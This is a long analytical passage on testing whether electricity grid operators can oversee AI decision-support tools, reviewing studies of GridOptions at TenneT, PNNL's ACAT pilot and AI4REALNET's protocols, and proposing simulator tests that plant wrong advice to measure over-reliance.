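In practice, a chain of steps can branch because operators may take the same action for different reasons. They may also open the coupler to separate the busbars so that a crew can work on one of them. Someone who sees an open coupler on the screen therefore cannot tell from its position why it was opened, and closing it to relieve congestion elsewhere could disrupt the crew's work.

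The five levels correspond to the lower five of the six levels of cognitive control. *A framework for describing interaction between human operators and autonomous, automated, and manual control systems* (Lundberg and Johansson, 2020) draws partly on this hierarchy and adds a sixth level, frames, at the top, because a model of the equipment does not cover judging what kind of situation has arisen.

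A model of a whole grid is much larger. Hilliard, Brath and Jamieson (2024), in *Work Domain Analysis of Electric Transmission Networks and Operation*, needed 193 concepts to represent the distinctions that experts make at a North American transmission operator and reliability coordinator. They used the model to design overview displays. Tran, Hilliard and Jamieson (2017), in *Keeping the Lights On Across the Continent*, built a similar model from interviews, focus groups and observations to work out what information operators need from new displays.

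*Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* uses examples from power plants to argue that the hierarchy has methodological and conceptual problems. Analysts could disagree even about the short chain above, since one might call "no line above its limit" a purpose and another might call it a measure of a purpose.

A more serious limit for dividing work is that the model contains no people. The chain is the same whether an operator, an optimisation program or a relay opens the coupler. *Integrating operator function in work domain analysis of electric grid operations* proposes adding the operator's part to the model. *Exploring Electric Transmission Operation with Cognitive Work Analysis Models* (Üreten, Olatoye and colleagues, 2021) is a preliminary study of the control tasks. But neither kind of model shows what people do with a particular tool on a particular occasion,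 so someone has to observe them using it.

### The GridOptions sessions

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) watched operators use GridOptions at TenneT. All eight of the tool's users took part, and all were senior operators. Each session took place in the control room with one operator.

The eight users in these sessions were the entire user group at the time, so the results describe every user rather than a sample. Eight is a small number, but large by the standards of the field. Wenskovitch's *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations for Power Grid Contingency Analysis*, for example, presents a way to quickly collect data on trust, workload and usability, and discusses results from a single pilot participant.

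In the first round, the operators filled in a questionnaire on trust and acceptance and did a cognitive walkthrough, a test in which users follow a set path through the software and researchers check whether they choose the correct action at each point. The researchers divided the path into 11 sub-tasks and noted whether the operator completed each one alone, completed it with help, or failed. No operator failed a sub-task. Four needed no help, two asked a question towards the end about the substation drawings, and two asked for help more often.

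The second round involved three of the eight. The researchers chose two operators who had done excellently in the walkthrough, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not distort the results, and a third who had done less well, to check whether walkthrough performance made a difference. They gave the three a few broad tasks and recorded how each carried them out in their own way. All three then filled in standard questionnaires on workload and usability.

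### The 20 steps by stage

The table condenses the 20 steps that the researchers drew up from the recordings.

| Stage | What the operator does | Perceptions | Decisions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (steps 1–4) | Decides to analyse the next day, opens the tool, chooses the day and version of the data | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Identifying the problem (5–10) | Reads the overview, finds the congested hours, opens a detailed table, sees which elements are overloaded and by how much | 3 | 2 | 1 |
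| Solving it (11–20) | Decides that remedial actions are necessary, adds the tool's plans to the overview, picks the best, checks its details and its switching actions | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 7 | 7 | 6 |

The operator performs all 20 steps. Step 4 matters more than the other actions because the operator selects the data behind every later view. If the operator picks an outdated forecast at this step, the plan can be wrong even if they perform the remaining 16 steps perfectly.

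Steps 13 to 18 repeat steps 5 to 10 in both type and level. Encouragingly, these operators checked the detail behind both the problem and the remedies.

The order of the steps is less encouraging, because operators identify the best plan at step 14 and open its details only afterwards, and the sequence contains no later decision. They may have been ready to change their minds when they opened the details, or just looking for confirmation. To tell which, the researchers would have needed a case where the details contradicted the overview.

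The levels also show where operators must use their own knowledge to get from one step to the next. At step 10 the operator compares the loading of different elements, which belongs to the level of implementation. At step 11 the operator concludes that remedial actions are necessary, which is a decision about goals, three levels higher. The tool displays the loadings, but the operator has to judge whether they require action. Lundberg and Johansson suggest using the chart to find such gaps between levels, because the operator needs the competence to bridge them. A TSO worried about deskilling could begin its training with the widest gaps.

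### Design accuracy and consistency across users

Viebahn and colleagues introduce two measures based on the sequence. Design accuracy compares what operators did with what the designers expected. Consistency across users measures how much operators differ from one another. The paper calculates both in the same way, treating the 20-step sequence as the average from which operators may deviate:

score = 100 − standard deviation

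Design accuracy was 100, because no operator did anything the designers had not foreseen. Consistency was 99.3, because operators sometimes skipped the substation drawing (steps 19 and 20). Such omissions apparently do not count against design accuracy.

The paper does not explain how it converts a sequence of steps into numbers, and the result depends on this. If one of three operators leaves out both drawing steps and the other two leave out nothing, the standard deviation in steps is √(4/3), or about 1.2, and the score is 98.8. The same omission is a deviation of 10 when measured as a percentage of the 20 steps, so the standard deviation becomes √(100/3), or about 5.8, and the score falls to 94.2. Counting in steps would also rule out low scores, since three operators who skipped all 20 steps would still get 80. Anyone comparing two tools with these measures would first have to choose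 a unit.

The researchers derived the sequence from the recordings and reported that it was exactly what the designers had expected, but they did not publish the expected sequence separately. The result would be more convincing if the designers wrote down their expectations before the first session and someone else made the comparison.

Even a carefully calculated score of 100 would be little evidence that the division of work is good. A tool with a single "accept" button would score 100 on both measures if every operator pressed it. GridOptions offers far more actions than that, but most of them only select a view of fixed data, so operators have few ways to act that the designers did not expect.

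Good oversight can lower the scores. For example, an operator who telephones a substation to confirm a coupler's position departs from the expected sequence and from what colleagues do. The omitted drawings are a milder case, because operators skipped them based on experience. Scores below 100 are therefore more useful, since researchers can ask the operator about each deviation. Viebahn and colleagues intend the measures partly to prompt such questions, and note that a mismatch can point to a design flaw.

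### Task success, usability, workload and trust

The other four scores come from the walkthrough and the questionnaires. All scores range from 0 to 100, and a lower workload score is better.

| Measure | Score | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Design accuracy | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency across users | 99.3 | 3 |
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Workload | 0.0 | 3 |

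A task success of 90 means that operators could navigate the tool mostly without help. The walkthrough defines success as correctly following the steps the designers intended, so it does not test whether operators end up with a good remedy.

The usability score is also high, but the three operators gave only middling ratings, 3 to 4 out of 5, to the statement that the tool was well integrated. They seem to have noticed a real shortcoming, since Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions as a standalone tool that still has to be connected with other support functions in the control room.

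The workload questionnaire asks about mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and the person's own performance. All three operators scored 0.0. This fits a session in which someone uses one tool for a few tasks, but it may not hold during a storm. The researchers also want to compare later versions of the tool with these results, and zero is a poor baseline because no version can score below it. The questionnaire could therefore show an increase in workload but not a decrease.

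Trust was the only moderate score, at 69.2. The operators had little familiarity with AI tools, were neutral about relying on AI, and disagreed about how much transparency they needed, but they were positive about AI's potential to support their work. A score of 69.2 may be too low if the tool is nearly always right, or dangerously high if it often fails. It matters more whether operators trust the tool when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. The sessions could not show this because they included no case of poor advice from the AI.

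Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge this gap and several others. The operators made so few mistakes that the study shows little about how they would recover from one. The results might have been different in a stressful situation. People with less trust in the AI might also behave differently, and the light workload would give them time to check it more closely. It is unclear whether using the tool would build trust in someone who started with very little.

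Another weakness is how the operators were chosen for recording. If two of the eight had used the tool in an unexpected way, a random selection of three would have had a 36 per cent chance of missing both. Choosing two of the three for their strong performance makes such a miss more likely if unexpected behaviour is more common among weaker performers, which seems plausible. Recording all eight would have taken only five more sessions.

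AI4REALNET, the European project behind this work, has also drawn up a broader set of tests. CORDIS describes 62 indicators and 12 scenarios for grids, railways and air traffic, along with programs that simulate failures and cyberattacks. Such disturbances could help fill the gap, but a simulator test would have to be designed specifically to show how operators respond to deliberately wrong advice.

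### What a fuller record would contain

None of the 20 recorded steps belongs to GridOptions, although the tool had already narrowed the choice to a few plans. Leyli-abadi and colleagues list the balance of tasks between AI and people among the indicators for judging how well the two work together. Calculated from this record, the balance would be 20 steps for people and none for the AI, which would ignore the tool's part in selecting the plans.

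Koster and colleagues' charts for a future version of the tool come closer. Of the 47 points in their three patterns of cooperation, 18 belong to the AI. The same notation would work for recordings. Viebahn and colleagues expect to add the AI's side once the tool and the operator work as a team, but it may be worth adding sooner because the tool already influences the choice.

Work outside the tool is missing too. Hilliard lists catching errors, communicating and "babysitting" automation (feeding it, monitoring it and cleaning up after it) among the tasks of control room staff. Much of this happens on the telephone or on another screen. The invented extract below shows how a record could cover both the tool's work and the operator's calls.

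| Time | Who | Type and level | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19:02 | Tool | Perception, physical | Loads a grid model in which the coupler at substation A is closed all day tomorrow |
| 19:04 | Tool | Decision, values | Keeps 24 plans and discards the rest |
| 19:20 | Operator | Perception, generic plan | Reads the overview for 40 seconds |
| 19:22 | Operator | Perception, physical | Learns by telephone that the coupler must stay open until noon for maintenance |
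| 19:25 | Operator | Decision, values | Rejects the plan with the lowest loading and gives the maintenance as the reason |

A recording of the screen alone would show the operator reading the overview for 40 seconds and then rejecting the best-looking plan for no visible reason. An analyst might count this as a mistake or as evidence of distrust. Including the telephone call makes it clear that the operator was right and that the tool's model was out of date.

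An analyst could compare such a record with the chain from the work domain analysis and check, at each level, whether a person or a machine had examined the relevant facts. No step in the GridOptions record concerns maintenance, although allowing maintenance is part of the purpose at the top of the chain. The operators may have already known the maintenance plans, or the grid model may have included them. Either would be fine, but the TSO should find out which is true, because if neither is, nobody is checking that maintenance can go ahead.

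Decisions are the hardest part to record. Lundberg and Johansson point out that tracking where an operator looks may not reveal the task, because different tasks can involve looking at the same things. Actions reveal more. When an air traffic controller clears an aircraft to land, an observer can infer that the controller should have checked the runway. Opening a table in GridOptions reveals less, since an operator might do it to test a plan or out of habit. Researchers could replay the recording to the operator soon afterwards and ask what each step was for. A second analyst could also classify the steps independently, to show how far the counts depend on one person's judgement.

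Recording each step takes time. Lundberg and Johansson had not measured how much effort their method requires, but they expected analysts to need software for longer episodes. A TSO could reduce the work by having the tool automatically log its own steps and the operator's clicks, and adding calls and interviews for only a few sessions a year.

Repeating the exercise would be more useful than making a single record very detailed. Viebahn and colleagues suggest also scoring patterns that recur within a session, such as the two matching passes through overview and detail. Tracking this score over several years could show whether operators still make the second pass. If they all stopped opening the details of the tool's plans, the differences between operators would not grow, so only a comparison with older recordings would show that a check had disappeared.

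## Testing operator and tool together in simulators

Recordings of normal sessions show what operators do when a tool works, but not whether they would notice bad advice. A TSO can test that safely only in a simulator, by deliberately giving operators bad advice. The simulator also holds the true state of the grid, so researchers can compare it with what the operators believe.

### Asking operators what they know

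Researchers can test an operator's situation awareness by pausing the simulation without warning, blanking the screens and asking about the grid. They then check the answers against the simulator's data. Alternatively, they can keep the simulation running and ask by telephone. The operator may then look up the answer, so the researchers also time the response, because someone who already knows where the problem is will find the answer faster.

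Pausing the simulation and blanking the screens to question operators partly tests their memory for figures they would normally look up. Asking questions while the simulation runs adds to their work and can give them a hint, since an operator asked about the voltage at a substation will probably check it. Mixing in questions about parts of the grid where nothing is wrong weakens the hint.

In PNNL's earlier training with four utilities, the trainer questioned operators at intervals during the simulation. Fallon gives an example for each level of awareness. The last column of the table suggests how a TSO could check the answers.

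| Level | PNNL's question, shortened | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What changed, and what were the key events? | The simulator's event log |
| Comprehension | What state is the system in, and which problems come first? | A ranking that experts agreed beforehand |
| Projection | How will the arming levels of a certain remedial action scheme change during the day? | The levels later in the simulation |

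PNNL's trainer rated each answer from 1 (incomplete awareness) to 5 (complete). Such ratings depend on the trainer's judgement, so it would help to have a second trainer rate the same answers.

The researchers also sorted the operators' comments into six themes. Three matched the levels of awareness, and the others were operating limits, strategy, and factors that could change the strategy. One operator said, "We don't like our 230 to go above 241 kV." Another could restore the grid alone but thought that a line from Bonneville, a neighbouring utility, would make it quicker. The last three themes support Fallon's finding that awareness alone did not capture operators' reasoning. Anyone testing oversight should therefore also ask operators what they would do next and what would change their minds.

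When operators are tested with a tool, the questions have to be about the grid itself. In the earlier example of the frozen meters, line 1 carries 700 MW while the screen shows 350. An operator who answers "350" has read the screen correctly but is wrong about the grid. Researchers who took the correct answers from the tool's display would record this as good awareness.

Evidence from process plants suggests that simulator tests need to measure operators' situation awareness separately from their performance and workload. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, tried an AI decision-support tool in a simulated control room. The tool could improve operators' performance and reduce their workload, but their situation awareness could fall as they came to depend on it.

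### Scoring the order in which operators open displays

To score the displays that trainees open in PNNL's critical-thinking course after an event, such as the loss of a power station, Fallon compares the observed sequence, O, with an "optimal" baseline, B, using two measures:

content accuracy = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

order accuracy = L / K

TP is the number of steps that appear in both sequences, FP the number of extra steps in O, and FN the number of steps missing from O. K is the number of steps the two sequences share. L is the length of their longest common subsequence, the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both, even if other steps come in between.

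Here is an invented example:

| Step | Baseline | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alarm summary | One-line diagram |
| 2 | One-line diagram | Alarm summary |
| 3 | Generation | Generation |
| 4 | Voltage | Weather |

The sequences share three displays: the alarm summary, the one-line diagram (a simplified map of the network) and generation. The operator opened one extra display, weather, and missed one, voltage, so content accuracy is 3 / (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.60. At most two of the three shared displays appear in the same order in both sequences, for example the alarm summary followed by generation, so order accuracy is 2/3 = 0.67.

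Order accuracy means little by itself. An operator who opened only the alarm summary would score 1.00 for order but 0.25 for content. An operator who opened all four baseline displays in reverse order would score 0.25 for order and 1.00 for content.

A more basic problem is that using a single optimal order can penalise expertise. The operator in the example may have opened the weather display because a storm was approaching and wind farms might shut down. They may have skipped the voltage display because the figures were on the wall. The formula counts the extra display and the missing one as equal errors, although an unnecessary look at the weather takes only a few seconds and a missed voltage problem could cause a blackout.

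A TSO could instead record several experienced operators and compare each trainee with the most similar one. If one of the experts had used the same sequence as the operator in the example, both scores would rise to 1.00. The trainer could also list the displays that nobody may skip and leave the order of the rest open. Even then, a low score is best used as a reason to ask the operator what they were looking for.

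### The PNNL recommender pilot of 2022

An earlier PNNL study, *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022), used several kinds of measure at once to test ACAT, a neural network that recommended remedies for violations found by contingency analysis. ACAT was an early prototype trained on a single grid model with a fixed layout, so its performance is weak evidence about tools in 2026. The trial is still useful because the measures gave conflicting results.

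The pilot had one participant, who worked in PNNL's simulated control room on three days. After training, he solved seven scenarios on a test grid with 118 nodes, both with ACAT and with only an operations manual. He repeated three of them without ACAT, and the table's figures for time, changes and violations come from the first of these trials. He could try a remedy on one console before applying it on a second, which represented the live grid. The software logged his actions, a chest harness recorded his heartbeat, and he filled in questionnaires on trust and workload after each trial.

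| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Workload questionnaire | Very little difference between working with and without ACAT |
| Heart rate variability | Higher workload with ACAT in three of six scenarios on all the measures, and in a fourth on some |
| Time to solve | Longer with ACAT in four of seven scenarios |
| Size of the changes made to the grid | Larger with ACAT in four of seven scenarios |
| Violations left on the live console | Fewer with ACAT in two scenarios, more in one, none either way in four |
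| Trust questionnaire | Lower for ACAT than for the manual on every scale in five of seven scenarios |

Heart rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats, which usually falls as mental effort increases. It can be hard to interpret. Wenskovitch and colleagues say in one passage that the heart data show a higher workload with ACAT in the hardest scenario, but in another they call the data for the two conditions similar.

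The participant gave his own performance the highest possible rating in every scenario. In one scenario, however, he found a complete remedy on the study console but left out a step on the live console, confident that fewer actions would be enough. The omission left a violation unresolved, and only the log of his actions showed this.

The researchers interpret the low trust as a sign that the tool was not ready for its users, even where it seemed to help. In one scenario, the participant's changes to the grid were about half as large with ACAT, although he took almost twice as long. But he had already solved that scenario without the tool, so practice may explain part of the improvement. He faced another, easy scenario twice without ACAT before he faced it with the tool, and then reused his solution, so that trial did not test ACAT. A better design would use different scenarios of similar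 difficulty.

He also had good reasons to distrust ACAT. It identified places on the grid by number, while operators know substations by name, and it recommended disconnecting customers too often. He solved every scenario without disconnecting any. To judge whether his trust was too low, the researchers would have needed to establish in advance which recommendations were good. They were studying how he responded to the advice and did not plant any errors.

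### What questionnaires, heartbeats and logs can show

| Measure | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | How demanding the work feels and how far operators say they trust the tool | Whether they were right |
| Physiological measures | Changes in effort during the task, without any questions | Whether the grid, the tool or the experiment caused the change |
| Logged behaviour | What operators opened, accepted and changed, and whether the grid ended within its limits | Their reasons, and what they saw on the wall or heard by telephone |

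A test of oversight should give the most weight to operators' behaviour, because it shows whether they stopped the bad action. Questionnaires and heart data can help explain the result. For instance, if operators accepted a wrong plan while reporting heavy time pressure, the TSO might try giving them more time first, and only then change the tool.

Logs are also the easiest data to collect in a working control room. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), a study of process plants, notes that operators may find eye trackers and electrode caps intrusive. The study instead used logs from a simulated formaldehyde plant, including reaction times and the number of procedures each person opened. Some of these measures helped predict whether people would deal with an alarm correctly. Most of the 92 participants were master's students, so these particular measures may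 not apply to experienced operators.

That study's design is useful for grids too. The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 23. The first group had no special aids, the second had filtered alarms, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had AI support as well. Comparing the fourth group with the third isolates the effect of the AI. If a trial introduced a new alarm screen and an AI tool together, researchers could not tell which had helped.

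Amazu and colleagues graded performance partly by comparing participants with one another, so the quickest quarter counted as "optimal" even if everyone was too slow. They also ranked the consequences, from a safe outcome to an imploded tank or an overheated reactor. Ranking consequences is the better model for a TSO, because an operator who finishes faster than any colleague has still failed if the line has already disconnected.

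### Planting wrong advice

*From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) attributes many failures of human-AI teams to over-reliance and under-reliance. It proposes measuring outcomes, reliance behaviour, safety signals and learning over time, because the model's accuracy alone does not show how well the team works.

To measure reliance, researchers have to know which advice is wrong. This is harder on a grid than in a quiz because, as Wenskovitch and colleagues point out, there is more than one way to remove a violation. Researchers could call advice wrong if following it would break the N-1 rule or endanger a crew. They could separately count plans that are safe but cost more than necessary.

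The operator also needs a fair chance to discover the error. Suppose the tool recommends closing a coupler, but its model does not include a crew working there. In the simulation, the maintenance list or a telephone call to the substation should reveal the crew. If neither these nor any other source does, the operator's acceptance of the plan shows only that they had no evidence against it.

In this invented example, operators in two control rooms each make 200 decisions. The tool is right in 160 cases and wrong in 40.

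| | Control room A | Control room B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 144 | 158 |
| Correct advice rejected | 16 | 2 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 14 | 28 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 26 | 12 |
| Under-reliance | 16/160 = 10% | 2/160 = about 1% |
| Over-reliance | 14/40 = 35% | 28/40 = 70% |
| Right responses overall | 170/200 = 85% | 170/200 = 85% |

Both control rooms respond correctly 85 per cent of the time, but B accepts wrong advice twice as often. Its operators miss most of the tool's errors, which is a problem if they are supposed to be the safeguard against them. The overall figure is a poor measure of oversight because an operator who accepted all the tool's advice would still be right in 80 per cent of cases.

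An operator who rejects wrong advice might do so for a mistaken reason, or might replace it with a worse plan. The test should therefore continue until the operator has dealt with the grid problem, and the researchers should then ask how the operator noticed the error.

Planting errors too often can make a test underestimate over-reliance. Operators will be suspicious of a tool that fails in one case out of five, and may check it far more carefully than one that normally fails once a month. To avoid this, a TSO could spread the planted errors over a year of ordinary simulator training. It should tell operators beforehand that some of the advice will be wrong, without saying when, and discuss each case with them afterwards. Otherwise they may feel tricked and lose confidence in both the training and the tool.

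### AI4REALNET's protocol

AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* is the most extensive published plan for testing grid operators and AI tools together in simulators. It applies the project's 62 indicators and 12 scenarios in two validation campaigns. According to CORDIS, it assesses technical performance, robustness and safety, and the best balance between AI and people.

The protocol also measures how well the system recovers from simulated failures and cyberattacks. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* lists trust, usability, collaboration, workload and user experience among the human-centred measures. Other measures cover co-learning, autonomy and the long-term effects on people. Researchers are to assess people through InteractiveAI, the project's operator interface.

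The summary does not mention measuring how often operators accept wrong advice. The project could measure this without building much, because the programs that simulate failures can already disturb the system. Researchers could simulate a fault that corrupts the data an AI agent uses but leaves a correct reading elsewhere on the screen, then log whether the operator notices the conflict before accepting the agent's plan.

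The project is also developing a Human Assessment Module, which AI4REALNET describes as estimating an operator's cognitive performance and stress from an electrocardiogram, using models adapted to each person. The module is meant to help set the system's level of autonomy in real time without questioning the operator. This could avoid interrupting a busy operator, but PNNL's pilot shows how uncertain such readings can be. If the module misclassified excitement as overload and the software took over more of the work, the operator might not know that the division of work had changed. A simulator test should therefore include false readings from the module as well as false advice.

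As of October 2026, the project's public record contains no results from grid operators tested under this protocol. Its publication list on CORDIS includes the GridOptions evaluation by Viebahn and colleagues, but those sessions contained no wrong advice. In February 2026, Bessa said the project planned to combine its software components on a computer at RTE in April. The project runs until March 2027, so operator results may still follow.

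### A minimum test

A TSO can find out whether a division of work is failing without using 62 indicators. Simulator tests under four conditions would reveal the most serious problems, provided that the cases are similarly difficult and different operators meet the conditions in different orders.

| Condition | Sign of a failing division |
|---|---|
| The tool gives correct advice | Operators reject it, or do worse than without the tool |
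| The tool gives wrong advice | Operators accept it although they could have found the error |
| The tool is off from the start | Operators cannot bring the grid within its limits in time |
| The tool stops partway without notice | Operators do not notice, or cannot work out what has changed |

The trial with the tool switched off shows whether operators could manage during an outage of the software. It also provides a baseline for judging the other results. Suppose operators solve 95 per cent of the cases when the tool is right, 70 per cent when it is off and 40 per cent when it is wrong. These figures are invented. If the tool is wrong in a share p of cases, it improves the average result as long as

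0.95(1 − p) + 0.40p > 0.70

which is true for any p below about 45 per cent. A tool that is wrong in 5 per cent of cases would raise the average from 70 to about 92 per cent, so the TSO would have good reason to use it. But its operators do much worse with wrong advice than with no advice at all, which means that they are not correcting the tool's errors. The TSO should then either improve their means of checking the tool or find a safeguard that does not depend on them.

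The test needs enough planted errors to show how often operators over-rely on the tool. If operators catch all of ten, the true rate of over-reliance could still be as high as 26 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If they catch all of 30, the upper limit is about 10 per cent. Fifteen operators with two planted errors each would supply the 30, although two cases from the same person provide less information than two from different people. The group should include newcomers who have always had the tool, because a loss of skill can go unnoticed in a trial with only experienced operators.

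The simulated shift should also include ordinary distractions, such as telephone calls and unrelated alarms, and enforce the real deadlines. An operator who catches an error when given ten quiet minutes to check might miss it when busy and given only three. Before the first session, the TSO should write down which results it would accept, because it will be tempted to excuse a poor result once it has paid for the tool.

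Trust and workload scores from a simulator may not hold in the control room. In robotics, *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) cites research in which trust in virtual and physical robots differed at first and converged with exposure. Differences in workload were less consistent. Comparing conditions within the same simulator is therefore safer than using a single score to predict what will happen on shift.

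A TSO should repeat the test after any major change to the tool, and at least part of it every year. An update that makes the tool more accurate can also make its remaining errors harder to notice, so operators who passed with the old version may fail with the new one.
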